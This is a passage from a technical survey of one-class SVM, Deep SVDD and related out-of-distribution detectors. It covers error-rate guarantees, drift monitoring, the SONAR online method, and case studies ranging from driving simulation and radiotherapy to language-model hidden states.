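If the system accepts an input whenever at least one detector accepts it, the overall type I error is at most 5%, however many classes there are. This is because the system rejects a normal input only if every detector does, including the one for its own class. But the system may also accept more OOD inputs than any single detector would. If each of ten detectors accepts 2% of OOD inputs, the system may accept as many as 20% of them.

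The system can instead use only the detector for the class the network predicts. This accepts fewer OOD inputs but makes the type I error depend on the network's accuracy. Suppose the network classifies 92% of normal inputs correctly, and a detector for the wrong class rejects 60% of the rest. The type I error is then 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 60%, or 9.4%. Many of these extra rejections are useful because they stop a wrong prediction, but they push the type I error above a 5% cap. To restore the cap, the user can set each threshold on the held-out inputs that the network assigns to that class, whether or not they belong to it.

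When detectors are attached to several layers, their wrong rejections can add up. If 13 detectors each reject 5% of normal inputs and the system rejects whatever any of them rejects, the type I error can reach 65%. If the detectors make mistakes independently, it is 49%. The user can avoid this by combining the scores first, as Wang and colleagues do, and setting one threshold on the combined score.

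### Training the network and the ball together

The arrangements so far take the features as given. Ruff and colleagues' method, Deep SVDD, trains a network specifically to map normal data into a small ball. If φ(x; W) is the output of a network with weights W, and c is a fixed centre, the problem is:

minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

The first two terms are those of SVDD. The last term penalises large weights in each layer l, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. Training alternates between updating the weights with R fixed and recalculating R with the weights fixed.

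The ν-property holds by the same argument, with R² in place of ρ, so at the best radius at most νn training points are outside the ball. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes setting R in practice to the 1 − ν quantile of the training points' distances from the center. As with the one-class SVM, this limits the rejection rate only on the training data.

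Ruff and colleagues also propose a simpler version without R or ν, which minimises the average squared distance to the centre. It needs a separate threshold, but it did slightly better in their experiments.

Both versions can fail by *collapse*, in which the network learns to give the same output c for every input. All distances are then zero, so the ball has radius zero and the fit looks perfect. Ruff and colleagues identify three ways in which this can happen:

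- If training can move the centre, it can set all the weights to zero and put c at the resulting constant output.
- If the network has bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input, these can produce c by themselves.
- If a unit's output has an upper or lower limit other than zero, large weights can push it to that limit for every input, so that it acts as a bias term.

They therefore remove the bias terms, use units without such limits, and fix c at the average output of the untrained or pretrained network. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) wrongly recommends units with bounded outputs, the opposite of the second precaution.

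A collapsed network still satisfies the ν-property, because no training point is outside the ball and all of them are on its boundary. Unlike a detector with a very narrow kernel, it accepts every input, so its type I error is 0% and its type II error is 100%.

*Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's main faults. *Restricted Generative Projection* points out that even without collapse, the ball may contain large empty regions, and the detector accepts any OOD input that the network maps there.

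On MNIST, the simpler version of Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 91.3% for the one-class SVM. On CIFAR-10 both averaged 64.8%, and the one-class SVM was clearly better for deer, frogs and trucks. So learning features from one class of normal images did not improve average detection on photographs. The classifiers in the previous experiments had learned richer features because they were trained to tell many classes apart.

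The support-vector bound does not apply to Deep SVDD. The bound holds only if deleting a training point inside the region leaves the detector unchanged, but in Deep SVDD every training point influences the network's weights. A user who wants a guarantee on the type I error needs held-out data.

### Alarms in a simulated car

Cai and Koutsoukos combined Deep SVDD with conformal p-values to monitor an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A neural network used camera images to estimate the distance to a stopped car, and a controller used this estimate to brake. The training images contained little or no rain. In heavier rain, the estimate could be wrong by almost 11 metres, and in one simulated drive this error caused a crash.

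A detector that raised an alarm for every low p-value would do so constantly at 20 frames a second. They therefore combined the p-values of the last N frames into one measure of evidence:

M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

Each factor averages 1 when p-values are uniform, as they should be for normal inputs. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the evidence by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The integral averages over all values of ε, so the user doesn't have to choose one. The system raises an alarm when log M exceeds a threshold τ.

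They simulated 200 drives. The rain stayed within the training range in 108 and exceeded it in 92.

| Frames N | Threshold τ | False alarms | Missed drives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.76 s |
| 10 | 14 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s |
| 20 | 17 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s |

The monitor took about 2.2 milliseconds per frame, less than the network that estimated the distance. With no false alarms in only 108 drives, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7% per drive at 95% confidence. If every drive lasted seven seconds, as one did, that would mean about 14 false alarms an hour. This limit also assumes that N and τ were fixed in advance, but Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that gave a short delay. The conformal guarantee doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate either, because consecutive frames are not independent.

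In a second experiment, the same approach detected lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving car. It raised an alarm in all 105 attacked drives, 69 of which ended in a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos do not report how often it raised an alarm on roads without these lines, so the type I error rate in this experiment is unknown.

### Checking organ outlines

Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the organs that the radiation should spare, and software can draw these outlines automatically. Zhao and colleagues cut out the part of the scan inside each outline, extracted features with ResNet-152, a large image network, and used a one-class SVM to recognise good outlines. The detector therefore checks the deployed model's output instead of its input. They added random noise in training to stand in for abnormal features, so the training was not purely one-class.

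Zhao and colleagues used scans of 60 patients, 48 for training and 12 for testing. Across five organs, the detector wrongly rejected 0% to 2% of good outlines and missed 2% to 6% of poor ones. It did worse on poor outlines that the researchers made by shifting, enlarging or shrinking good ones. For shrunken outlines of the spinal cord, the average of the two error rates was 19%. If the detector still wrongly rejected 2% of good outlines, it missed 36% of the shrunken ones.

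An ordinary classifier trained on both good and poor outlines did almost as well on the original test but much worse on the artificial errors, where the average of its two error rates ranged from 30% to 56%. Guessing would give 50%. This supports using one-class training when future errors may differ from past ones.

The type I error is uncertain because the outlines come from only 12 patients, and neighbouring slices of one patient are far from independent. The formula that defines a good outline also probably has its signs reversed. As printed, it requires an outline to be more than one standard deviation better than average on all three quality measures, which few outlines could achieve, yet the paper counts only 12% to 16% as poor.

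### Comparison with other detectors

Most recent detectors for classifiers use one of three kinds of score:

- Logit-based scores use the classifier's raw outputs, one per class. The energy score, for instance, adds up their exponentials and takes the logarithm, as *MM++* (2026) defines it.
- Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the k-th closest training point in the space of features. They assume little about the data but must store the training features.
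- Mahalanobis scores need only the class means and one covariance matrix, but assume that every class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape. A newer variant, Mahalanobis++, first scales every feature vector to length 1. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that this stops the vector's length from affecting the score.

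A one-class SVM falls between the last two. It can follow clusters of any shape, like a nearest-neighbour detector, but stores only the support vectors.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis-type score was the best of their 21 detectors, or within 2.3 percentage points of the best, for every image classifier they tested. On their own difficult set, changing the classifier barely reduced the share of OOD images missed at a type I error of 5%, from 65.0% in the earlier example to 64.4% at best. Errors in test sets can also distort such figures. When Rozumnyi and colleagues cleaned 11 popular sets of OOD images, the average share missed fell from 22.6% to 12.2%.

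The ranking changes with the networks and data. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 68.3% for the plain Mahalanobis distance on three image benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for the highest class probability. A version of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts the distance to the overall mean reached 84.2%.

Recent work offers less evidence on the one-class SVM itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) fits a one-class SVM and four other detectors to the same pretrained features, then selects the detector with the highest AUROC on each data set. This is a fair way to set a strong baseline for a new method, but a user without OOD examples could not make that selection. In *NetVAD*, an isolation forest outperformed the one-class SVM. Together, these results give no reason to expect a one-class SVM to beat simpler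 scores on good features.

### Hidden states of language models

*AP-OOD* (2026) notes that many of these detectors assume a classifier with a fixed set of classes, so they do not transfer directly to language models. A one-class SVM needs only feature vectors, so it can use a language model's hidden states, the vectors that the model's layers compute for each piece of text.

Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, trained one-class SVMs on the hidden states of two models with about 3 billion parameters each. The normal texts were about machine learning, and the abnormal ones included a request for a margarita recipe. Some layers separated the two very well, but the experiment used only 20 texts for training, 20 for setting the threshold and 20 for testing. Only ten of the test texts were normal, so even a detector that accepted all ten could have a type I error rate as high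 as 26%, at 95% confidence. Pan also set the threshold using labelled abnormal texts and compared many layers on the same test set, so the best results are probably too optimistic.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, using six language models and treating safe texts as normal and unsafe ones as abnormal. They handled the thousands of dimensions in each hidden state without relying on a kernel. Their simplest method translates each hidden state into a longer list of 16,384 features, of which only about 100 are active for a typical text. It then groups the safe texts into clusters and measures a new text's distance from the nearest cluster centre, using only the most frequently active features.

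| Detector | AUROC, lowest to highest over six models |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 75.6% to 91.4% |
| Distance to cluster centres | 76.2% to 93.7% |
| Linear classifier trained on safe and unsafe texts | 97.2% to 99.3% |

A detector with an AUROC of 93.7% can still miss many unsafe texts. If the scores of safe and unsafe texts followed two bell curves with equal spread, it would miss about 30% of unsafe texts at a type I error of 5%. The linear classifier did far better on the kinds of unsafe text in its training data, but this comparison doesn't measure how well it detects new kinds, which are the reason for using a one-class detector.

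### How many alarms are real?

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 daily inputs were abnormal, and a type I error rate of 5% produced 4,995 mistaken alarms. If the detector catches 80% of the abnormal inputs, only 80 of its 5,075 alarms, or 1.6%, are real.

In general, if π is the share of abnormal inputs, d the share of them that the detector catches, and α the type I error, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

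α would have to be 0.08% for half of the alarms to be real with d still at 80%. Certifying such a low rate with 95% confidence takes at least 3,744 held-out normal inputs. In practice, d also falls when the user lowers the threshold. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs follow two bell curves with equal spread, α has to fall to about 0.012% before half of the alarms are real, and the detector then catches only about 12% of abnormal inputs.

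Combining several observations can help more than moving the threshold. If the system raised an alarm only after three rejections in a row, and the rejections were independent, it would catch 51% of abnormal episodes with a false-alarm rate of 0.0125%, and 80% of alarms would be real. But consecutive camera frames are not independent. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's normal drives, an unfamiliar speed-limit sign made the evidence rise until the car had passed it.

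The same calculation gives a much better result for the radiotherapy detector, because poor outlines are common. If 14% of outlines are poor, and the detector catches 96% of them with a type I error of 2%, about 89% of the outlines it flags are poor.

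## What happens to the rejection rate when normal data change?

In the earlier example of two bell curves, a cut-off of 1.645 gave a type I error of 5% and a type II error of 36%. Suppose the inputs are readings from a sensor that drifts as it ages. If its normal readings rise by 0.5 on average, the type I error increases to 12.6%, and if they rise by 1, it increases to 26%. Drift in the other direction is harder to notice. If all readings fall by 0.5, the type I error drops to 1.6%, but the type II error rises to 56%.

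The guarantees for independent data from one distribution no longer hold when the distribution of normal data changes. The margin bound relies on swapping training points with new inputs, the support-vector bound on treating a new input as a left-out training point, and a conformal p-value on a new normal input being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. All three steps require old and new normal inputs to come from the same distribution. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that a classifier can meet a type I error cap on the old data but exceed it on the new data. The bound for shifted data by Campi and colleagues is an exception, but it covers only shifts up to a size that the user has to state in advance.

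Retraining a standard one-class SVM after every input to keep up with changing normal data can take time on the order of T⁴ in total for T inputs. Suk and Kpotufe propose a variant called SONAR that instead makes one small correction per input and then discards the input.

### Random Fourier features

With a Gaussian kernel, w is a weighted sum over all the training points, including those that have not arrived yet. SONAR avoids this by replacing the infinite-dimensional feature space with a finite one. The replacement rests on a property of the Gaussian kernel:

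k(x, y) = E[cos(ω·(x − y))]

Here ω is a random vector whose coordinates are independent normal draws with standard deviation 1/σ. The user draws d such vectors once and represents every input by 2d numbers, called random Fourier features:

z(x) = (1/√d) (sin ω₁·x, cos ω₁·x, …, sin ω_d·x, cos ω_d·x)

Since sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b), the inner product of z(x) and z(y) is the average of d cosines, which approximates k(x, y). Every z(x) has length exactly 1, as with the Gaussian kernel itself. (Suk and Kpotufe print the factor as √(2/d), which would double every similarity.)

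The standard deviation of the approximation is (1 − k²)/√(2d), where k is the true similarity. For two distant inputs, this is 0.02 with 1,000 random vectors and 0.09 with 59. The paper's formula gives roughly 59 vectors for its experiments in the plane. The vector w now has 2d entries, however long the stream runs.

### The SONAR objective

Writing x for the feature vector of an input, SONAR solves

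minimise ½(‖w‖² + ρ²) − νρ + E[(ρ − w·x)₊]

The standard objective, multiplied by ν, has (ν/2)‖w‖² in place of the first term and no ρ² term. With w fixed, it therefore has no built-in curvature in ρ, and for a finite sample it is piecewise linear in ρ. That is why every threshold in an interval was optimal in the five-point example at ν = 0.4.

The ρ² term makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it stays convex after ½(‖w‖² + ρ²) is subtracted. The remainder is convex because it is the linear term −νρ plus an average of convex functions. The objective therefore has exactly one best pair (w, ρ), and any pair whose objective is within g of the minimum lies within √(2g) of it. A method that brings the objective close to its minimum therefore also brings the detector close to the right one.

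The limit on the type I error comes from the same balancing argument as for the standard objective. Raising ρ by a tiny amount h now also costs ρh, because of the ρ² term, so at the optimum

P(score < ρ) ≤ ν − ρ ≤ P(score ≤ ρ)

The type I error is therefore at most ν − ρ, which is less than ν because ρ is positive whenever the normal data have a positive margin.

The condition for w limits how large ρ can be. For continuous data, w is the average of x over all normal inputs, with accepted inputs counted as zero. Its length is therefore at most the type I error, ν − ρ. The threshold ρ is at most ‖w‖, because no score exceeds ‖w‖. Combining the two bounds gives ρ ≤ ν − ρ, so ρ is at most ν/2. With ν = 1%, the optimal threshold is at most 0.005.

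### Does SONAR have a larger margin?

Suk and Kpotufe prove that SONAR's margin ρ/‖w‖ is at least r*, the largest margin that separates every possible normal input from the origin without slack. They present this as an advantage over the one-class SVM, since a larger margin means a smaller accepted cap in feature space. However, their appendix proves the same lower bound for the standard one-class SVM with slack, which is the version people use.

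The optimality conditions show that the two methods differ only in their settings. In the standard problem, the rejected share is ν, and w is the average described above divided by ν. In SONAR, the rejected share is ν − ρ, and w is the average itself. Dividing SONAR's w and ρ by ν − ρ therefore leaves the boundary unchanged and gives a solution of the standard problem at the setting ν − ρ.

This reverses the claimed advantage. Raising ν lowers the penalty on slack and never reduces the standard method's margin, so the standard method's margin is at least as large as SONAR's at the same ν. In the five-point example with ν = 0.5, SONAR's solution has ρ = 1/6 and matches the standard method at ν = 1/3. It accepts all five points with a margin of 0.71, while the standard method at ν = 0.5 rejects two of them and has a margin of 0.90.

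SONAR's real advantage is that it converges faster. The squared distance between its solution and the best (w, ρ) shrinks roughly as ln T/T. The general rate for the standard objective is slower because that objective is not strongly convex.

### One correction per input

SONAR uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w and ρ after each input as if that input represented the whole distribution. With a step size of 1/t at input number t, the rule is:

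- If the detector accepts the input, w shrinks by a fraction 1/t, and ρ moves a fraction 1/t of the way towards ν.
- If the detector rejects it, w moves a fraction 1/t of the way towards x, and ρ moves the same fraction of the way towards ν − 1.

Adding up these steps gives a simple result. After t inputs, w is the sum of the rejected inputs divided by t, and

ρ = ν − (share of the stream rejected so far)

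If similarities are never negative, neither are the scores, so no input is rejected while ρ is negative. The identity above then implies that the share rejected cannot exceed ν + 1/t, however the data change. Unlike the earlier guarantees, this bound does not require the inputs to be independent. But it limits only the running total, and it holds even if the region fits the data poorly, because the threshold falls after each rejection.

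### The sample size behind the guarantee

For independent data from one distribution, Suk and Kpotufe also bound the type I error of the detector in use. If the user multiplies its threshold by 1 − ε, the error is below ν with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

T/ln T ≥ constant × ln(1/δ)/(εν)²

The classical margin bound also needs a lowered threshold. With ν = 1%, a threshold lowered by 10% and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 3 million times the constant. If the constant were 1, T would have to be about 53 million. The paper doesn't specify the constant. Its proof also includes a factor that can reach 16 when the margin is only 1/2, which would raise T to about a billion.

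The requirement is so large because the threshold is at most 0.005. Lowering it by 10% therefore changes it by at most 0.0005, while the random error in w and ρ shrinks only about as fast as 1/√T. By comparison, 299 held-out normal inputs are enough to set a threshold that caps the type I error at 1% with the same confidence.

### Carrying a detector through a change

Now suppose that the normal distribution changes after input t₀ and SONAR continues without a restart. Suk and Kpotufe show that the type I error at a later step t is at most

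P(w₀·x < ρ₀ + ν(t − t₀)/t₀)

where w₀ and ρ₀ describe the detector at the time of the change and x is a new normal input. The updated detector thus rejects no more than the old one would with a slightly higher threshold. The proof follows from the update rule. Multiplying w and ρ by t turns the updates into running sums, in which each step adds ν to the threshold and each rejection only makes later rejections less likely. Dropping the effect of the rejections leaves the bound.

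With ν = 1% and a change in the normal data after 10,000 inputs, the bound adds 0.001 to the old threshold after 1,000 further inputs and 0.01 after 10,000. Since the old threshold is at most 0.005, the bound is useful only for a short time. It is also useful only if the old detector suits the new data. If that detector rejects every new normal input, the bound is 100%.

The theorem adds a second limit, meant for longer periods, which does not depend on the old detector. The appendix proves only the first limit. The second does not follow directly from the result for a single distribution, because the step size has not been reset. After 1,000 new inputs, the old solution still makes up 91% of the current one.

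### SONARC: restarting after a change

When the old detector is no use, a fresh start is better. SONARC runs SONAR alongside about log₂ T copies of it, or 16 for a stream of 100,000 inputs. Copy m starts afresh every 2ᵐ inputs. If the distribution has not changed, every copy approaches the same solution, so a large gap between two copies indicates a change. SONARC restarts everything when

‖(w, ρ) − (wₘ, ρₘ)‖² ≥ C ln(T) ln(1/δ)/2ᵐ

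for some m, where (wₘ, ρₘ) is the last finished solution of copy m.

Suk and Kpotufe prove that, for a large enough constant C, with probability at least 1 − δ, a restart happens only if the best (w, ρ) has changed. If the data stay stable for a period and no restart happens, the type I guarantee with a lowered threshold holds in the second half of that period. But the period must contain at least about as many inputs as the sample size above, which is many millions at ν = 1%.

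The test is also insensitive when ν is small. At ν = 1%, the squared distance between two optimal solutions is at most about 0.0002. With C = 1, T = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side of the test falls below 0.0002 only if 2ᵐ exceeds 150,000, which is longer than the stream. Suk and Kpotufe therefore tuned the restart threshold by hand in their experiments.

### Simulated changes

The simulations use ν = 1%, a kernel width of 1 and two-dimensional data, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The online type I error is the share of normal inputs that the detector rejected as they arrived.

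| Normal data | Result |
|---|---|
| Two fixed clusters, 20,000 inputs | SONAR's online type I error was slightly lower than the standard method's, and the margins were similar |
| Two clusters that move three times, 40,000 inputs | SONAR had a lower online type I error in the later phases and a tighter region |
| Two clusters whose standard deviation halves, 20,000 inputs | SONAR did well without a restart, and restarting it made it needlessly conservative |
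| Two clusters that jump to random places nine times, 100,000 inputs | SONARC nearly matched a version restarted at the true change points, while SONAR without restarts had more errors and a smaller margin |
| Points in a disc, with more of them on one side after the change, 10,000 inputs | SONARC did not restart, while a general-purpose change detector did |

In the fourth simulation, which had nine true changes, SONARC restarted 8.85 times on average. In the last simulation, the frequencies of different normal inputs changed but the boundary did not, and SONARC treats such a change as harmless. The version with a general-purpose detector restarted unnecessarily, but both versions ended with an online type I error of 0.03%.

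### Online and final error rates

Suk and Kpotufe also tested the methods on sensor readings from a water circulation loop, with eight features and ν = 0.5%. They did not use the readings labelled abnormal for training.

| | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| SONARC, online | 0.072% | 55.1% |
| SONAR's final detector, applied to the whole data set | 38% | 26.6% |

The type I error in the second row is more than 500 times that in the first. Restarts do not explain the difference, because SONAR and SONARC had similar online type I errors.

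The online figure comes from testing each reading with the detector at that moment, whose threshold has just adapted to similar readings. At ν = 0.5%, one rejection lowers the threshold about 199 times as much as one acceptance raises it, so a few rejections after a change are enough for the detector to accept the new readings. The final detector has one fixed w and ρ, learned from the whole stream, and is tested on readings from every earlier phase. Suk and Kpotufe also standardise each reading with the mean and variance of the data so far, so the same raw reading can have different standardised values at different times.

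The online figures may also be too low. The text describes the readings as unseen, but the printed formula applies the detector to each reading after the detector has been updated on it. If the code follows the formula, the count will miss some readings that the detector would have rejected before the update.

A low online type I error therefore does not mean that a frozen detector would keep the same rate. SONARC's low type I error also came with a high type II error, since it missed more than half of the abnormal readings. Restarts reduced the type II error early in the stream but caused SONARC to reject slightly more normal readings. The restart threshold was the largest value tried that produced at least one restart, so the test does not show that SONARC would have found the changes without that tuning.

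The second real data set contained network traffic from smart devices, reduced to a single feature, and ν was set to 10%. SONAR had a lower type I error than the standard method but a higher type II error, as expected if SONAR behaves like the standard method at a smaller ν. SONARC did not restart at any threshold, which suggests this traffic hardly changed.

On the water data, SONAR reached a larger margin than the standard method trained with the same kind of updates. If both methods were solved exactly on the same data, SONAR's margin could not be larger, so the difference must come from how the updates behave on a finite, changing stream.

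### Detecting that something has changed

The simplest way to tell when a fixed detector needs replacing is to monitor its rejection rate. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, sorted Android malware by date into batches of 50 and trained a one-class SVM on one batch. They compared the ratio of rejected to accepted samples in that batch with the ratio in the next, and retrained a separate malware classifier whenever the two ratios differed by more than a set amount.

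A neural network trained once classified 82.5% of samples correctly on average, compared with 96.7% when retrained on every batch. Retraining only after an alarm achieved accuracy comparable to retraining on every batch, with far fewer retrained models. The one-class SVM generally gave better alarms than two alternatives.

However, this comparison is a biased test for drift. The first ratio comes from the SVM's own training data and the second from new data, so the second tends to be higher even when nothing has changed. The comparison is also noisy, because at a rejection rate of 10%, a batch of 50 has about 5 rejections, give or take 2. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared alarm settings by the accuracy they produced and tuned the classifiers on test data, an approach they describe as giving an upper bound on performance. A new user would have neither the accuracy results nor the test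 data in advance.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, offer a monitor with a guarantee. It works with any fixed score, including that of a one-class SVM:

1. Keep n normal scores, unused in training, as a permanent reference set.
2. For each new input, compute p, the share of reference scores that are no higher than its score.
3. Before each input arrives, bet part of an imaginary fortune on whether p will be above or below 1/2.
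4. Raise an alarm when the fortune reaches 1/α times its starting value.

If nothing has changed, p averages about 1/2 and no bet is profitable on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of ever reaching the alarm level is at most α. The reference set must stay fixed, because adding new scores to it would gradually make shifted inputs look typical.

Since the reference set is only a sample, each bet also includes a penalty for possible sampling error. A simple version of the penalty is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which is 0.043 for 1,000 reference scores and δ = 5%. With α also at 5%, the total probability of a false alarm is at most 9.75%. The monitor can accumulate evidence of a change only if the average p moves away from 1/2 by more than the penalty. When the sensor's normal readings rise by 0.5, the average p falls to 0.36, a change larger than the penalty. A drift that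 spreads the scores out evenly in both directions could leave the average at 1/2 and go unnoticed.

Late changes are harder to detect because bets placed during a long period without change lose money that later bets must win back. In an earlier method, the median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal inputs. Liu and colleagues divide the starting fortune among many bettors with different starting times, so the one that starts just after the change has no losses to recover. The delay then grows only logarithmically with the time before the change. They prove that no method with the same lifetime limit on false alarms can achieve slower growth for all change times. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, their monitor detected changes two to five times faster than earlier monitors.

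### Harmless drift or abnormal inputs?

An alarm of this kind shows that the scores have changed, but not why. Suppose a detector's rejection rate rises from 5% to 10%. Normal inputs may have drifted, raising the type I error to 10%. Or the type I error may still be 5%, while 6.25% of inputs are now abnormal and the detector catches 85% of them. The first case calls for a new threshold, and the second for an investigation.

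Checking a sample of the rejected inputs by hand distinguishes the two cases. Nearly all of them are normal in the first case, while about 53% are abnormal in the second, so even 50 checks would usually be enough.

A detector that updates itself without such checks can learn to accept a fault. For example, if SONAR has processed 10,000 normal inputs at ν = 1%, with ρ at its highest optimal value of 0.005, a fault may then start producing identical inputs that have no similarity to anything earlier. Each rejected copy moves w towards the fault and lowers the threshold. After 26 copies, the fault's score exceeds the threshold and the alarms stop. The experiments on real data could not show this because they used labels to keep abnormal inputs out of training, which a deployed system cannot do unless somebody supplies the labels.

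The true labels of the monitored model's inputs can help to tell harmless drift from harmful change. *WATCH*, a monitoring method by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, uses them to run two betting monitors side by side. One looks only at the inputs. The other looks at the model's errors, and after the first has detected a shift, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. There are three main outcomes:

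- The inputs have shifted but the reweighted errors look as expected. The shift is mild, and there is no alarm.
- The inputs have shifted and reweighting cannot account for the errors. The new inputs lie too far from the old ones.
- The errors have changed but the inputs have not. The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed.

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A shift towards young adults, who are well represented in the training data, is harmless, but a shift towards patients much older than any in that data is harmful. So is the arrival of a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

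Reweighting can also correct a one-class SVM's threshold. Suppose the detector rejects 3% of clear road photographs and 40% of foggy ones. If the foggy share of normal photographs rises from 1% to 20%, the type I error rises from 3.4% to 10.4%. The threshold can be recomputed without new data by giving the foggy calibration photographs more weight, so that they make up 20% of the total. This works only if the calibration set contains enough foggy photographs and the user knows how common fog has become.

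### Recalibrating with few new examples

After a large change, the user needs new normal examples but has few at first. Kalan and colleagues combine a small new data set with a large old one, each containing both normal and abnormal examples. They find the detectors that perform well on the new data, then use the old data to choose among them. If the old data are irrelevant, the result is about as good as using the new data alone. An earlier paper, *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025), covered only changes in the abnormal inputs.

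They tested the method on detecting heavy rain at a new location, with a cap of 10% on the type I error and 40 new examples of each class. The method kept the type I error close to the cap, while training on the new examples alone exceeded the cap by more. But the theorem behind the method does not cover such small samples. Even in the most favourable case, it requires about 15,000 new normal examples for a guarantee with 80% confidence.

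A user with 40 new normal examples can get a firmer guarantee by keeping the old score and resetting the threshold to reject only inputs that score below all 40. The type I error is then at most 10% with 98.5% confidence, and 2.4% on average. The 40 examples must be independent draws from the new distribution, and the user has to repeat the procedure after the next change. A new threshold does not improve the score itself, so only retraining can help if the old score no longer separates normal from abnormal inputs.

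Normal data can change between places as well as over time, for example when a hospital group installs the same detector at a new site. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies SVDD to whole distributions. The method averages φ(x) over each known site's data, which gives one point in feature space per site, and puts a ball around these points. If the sites are independent draws from a common population of sites, the probability that a new site falls outside a slightly enlarged ball is at most ν plus two terms that shrink as the number of sites M grows.

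One of those terms is √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)). At 95% confidence, it is 27% with M = 20 sites and falls below 5% only with 600. The bound also applies to the new site's average position in feature space, so a detector trained elsewhere could still reject many individual inputs from a site inside the ball.
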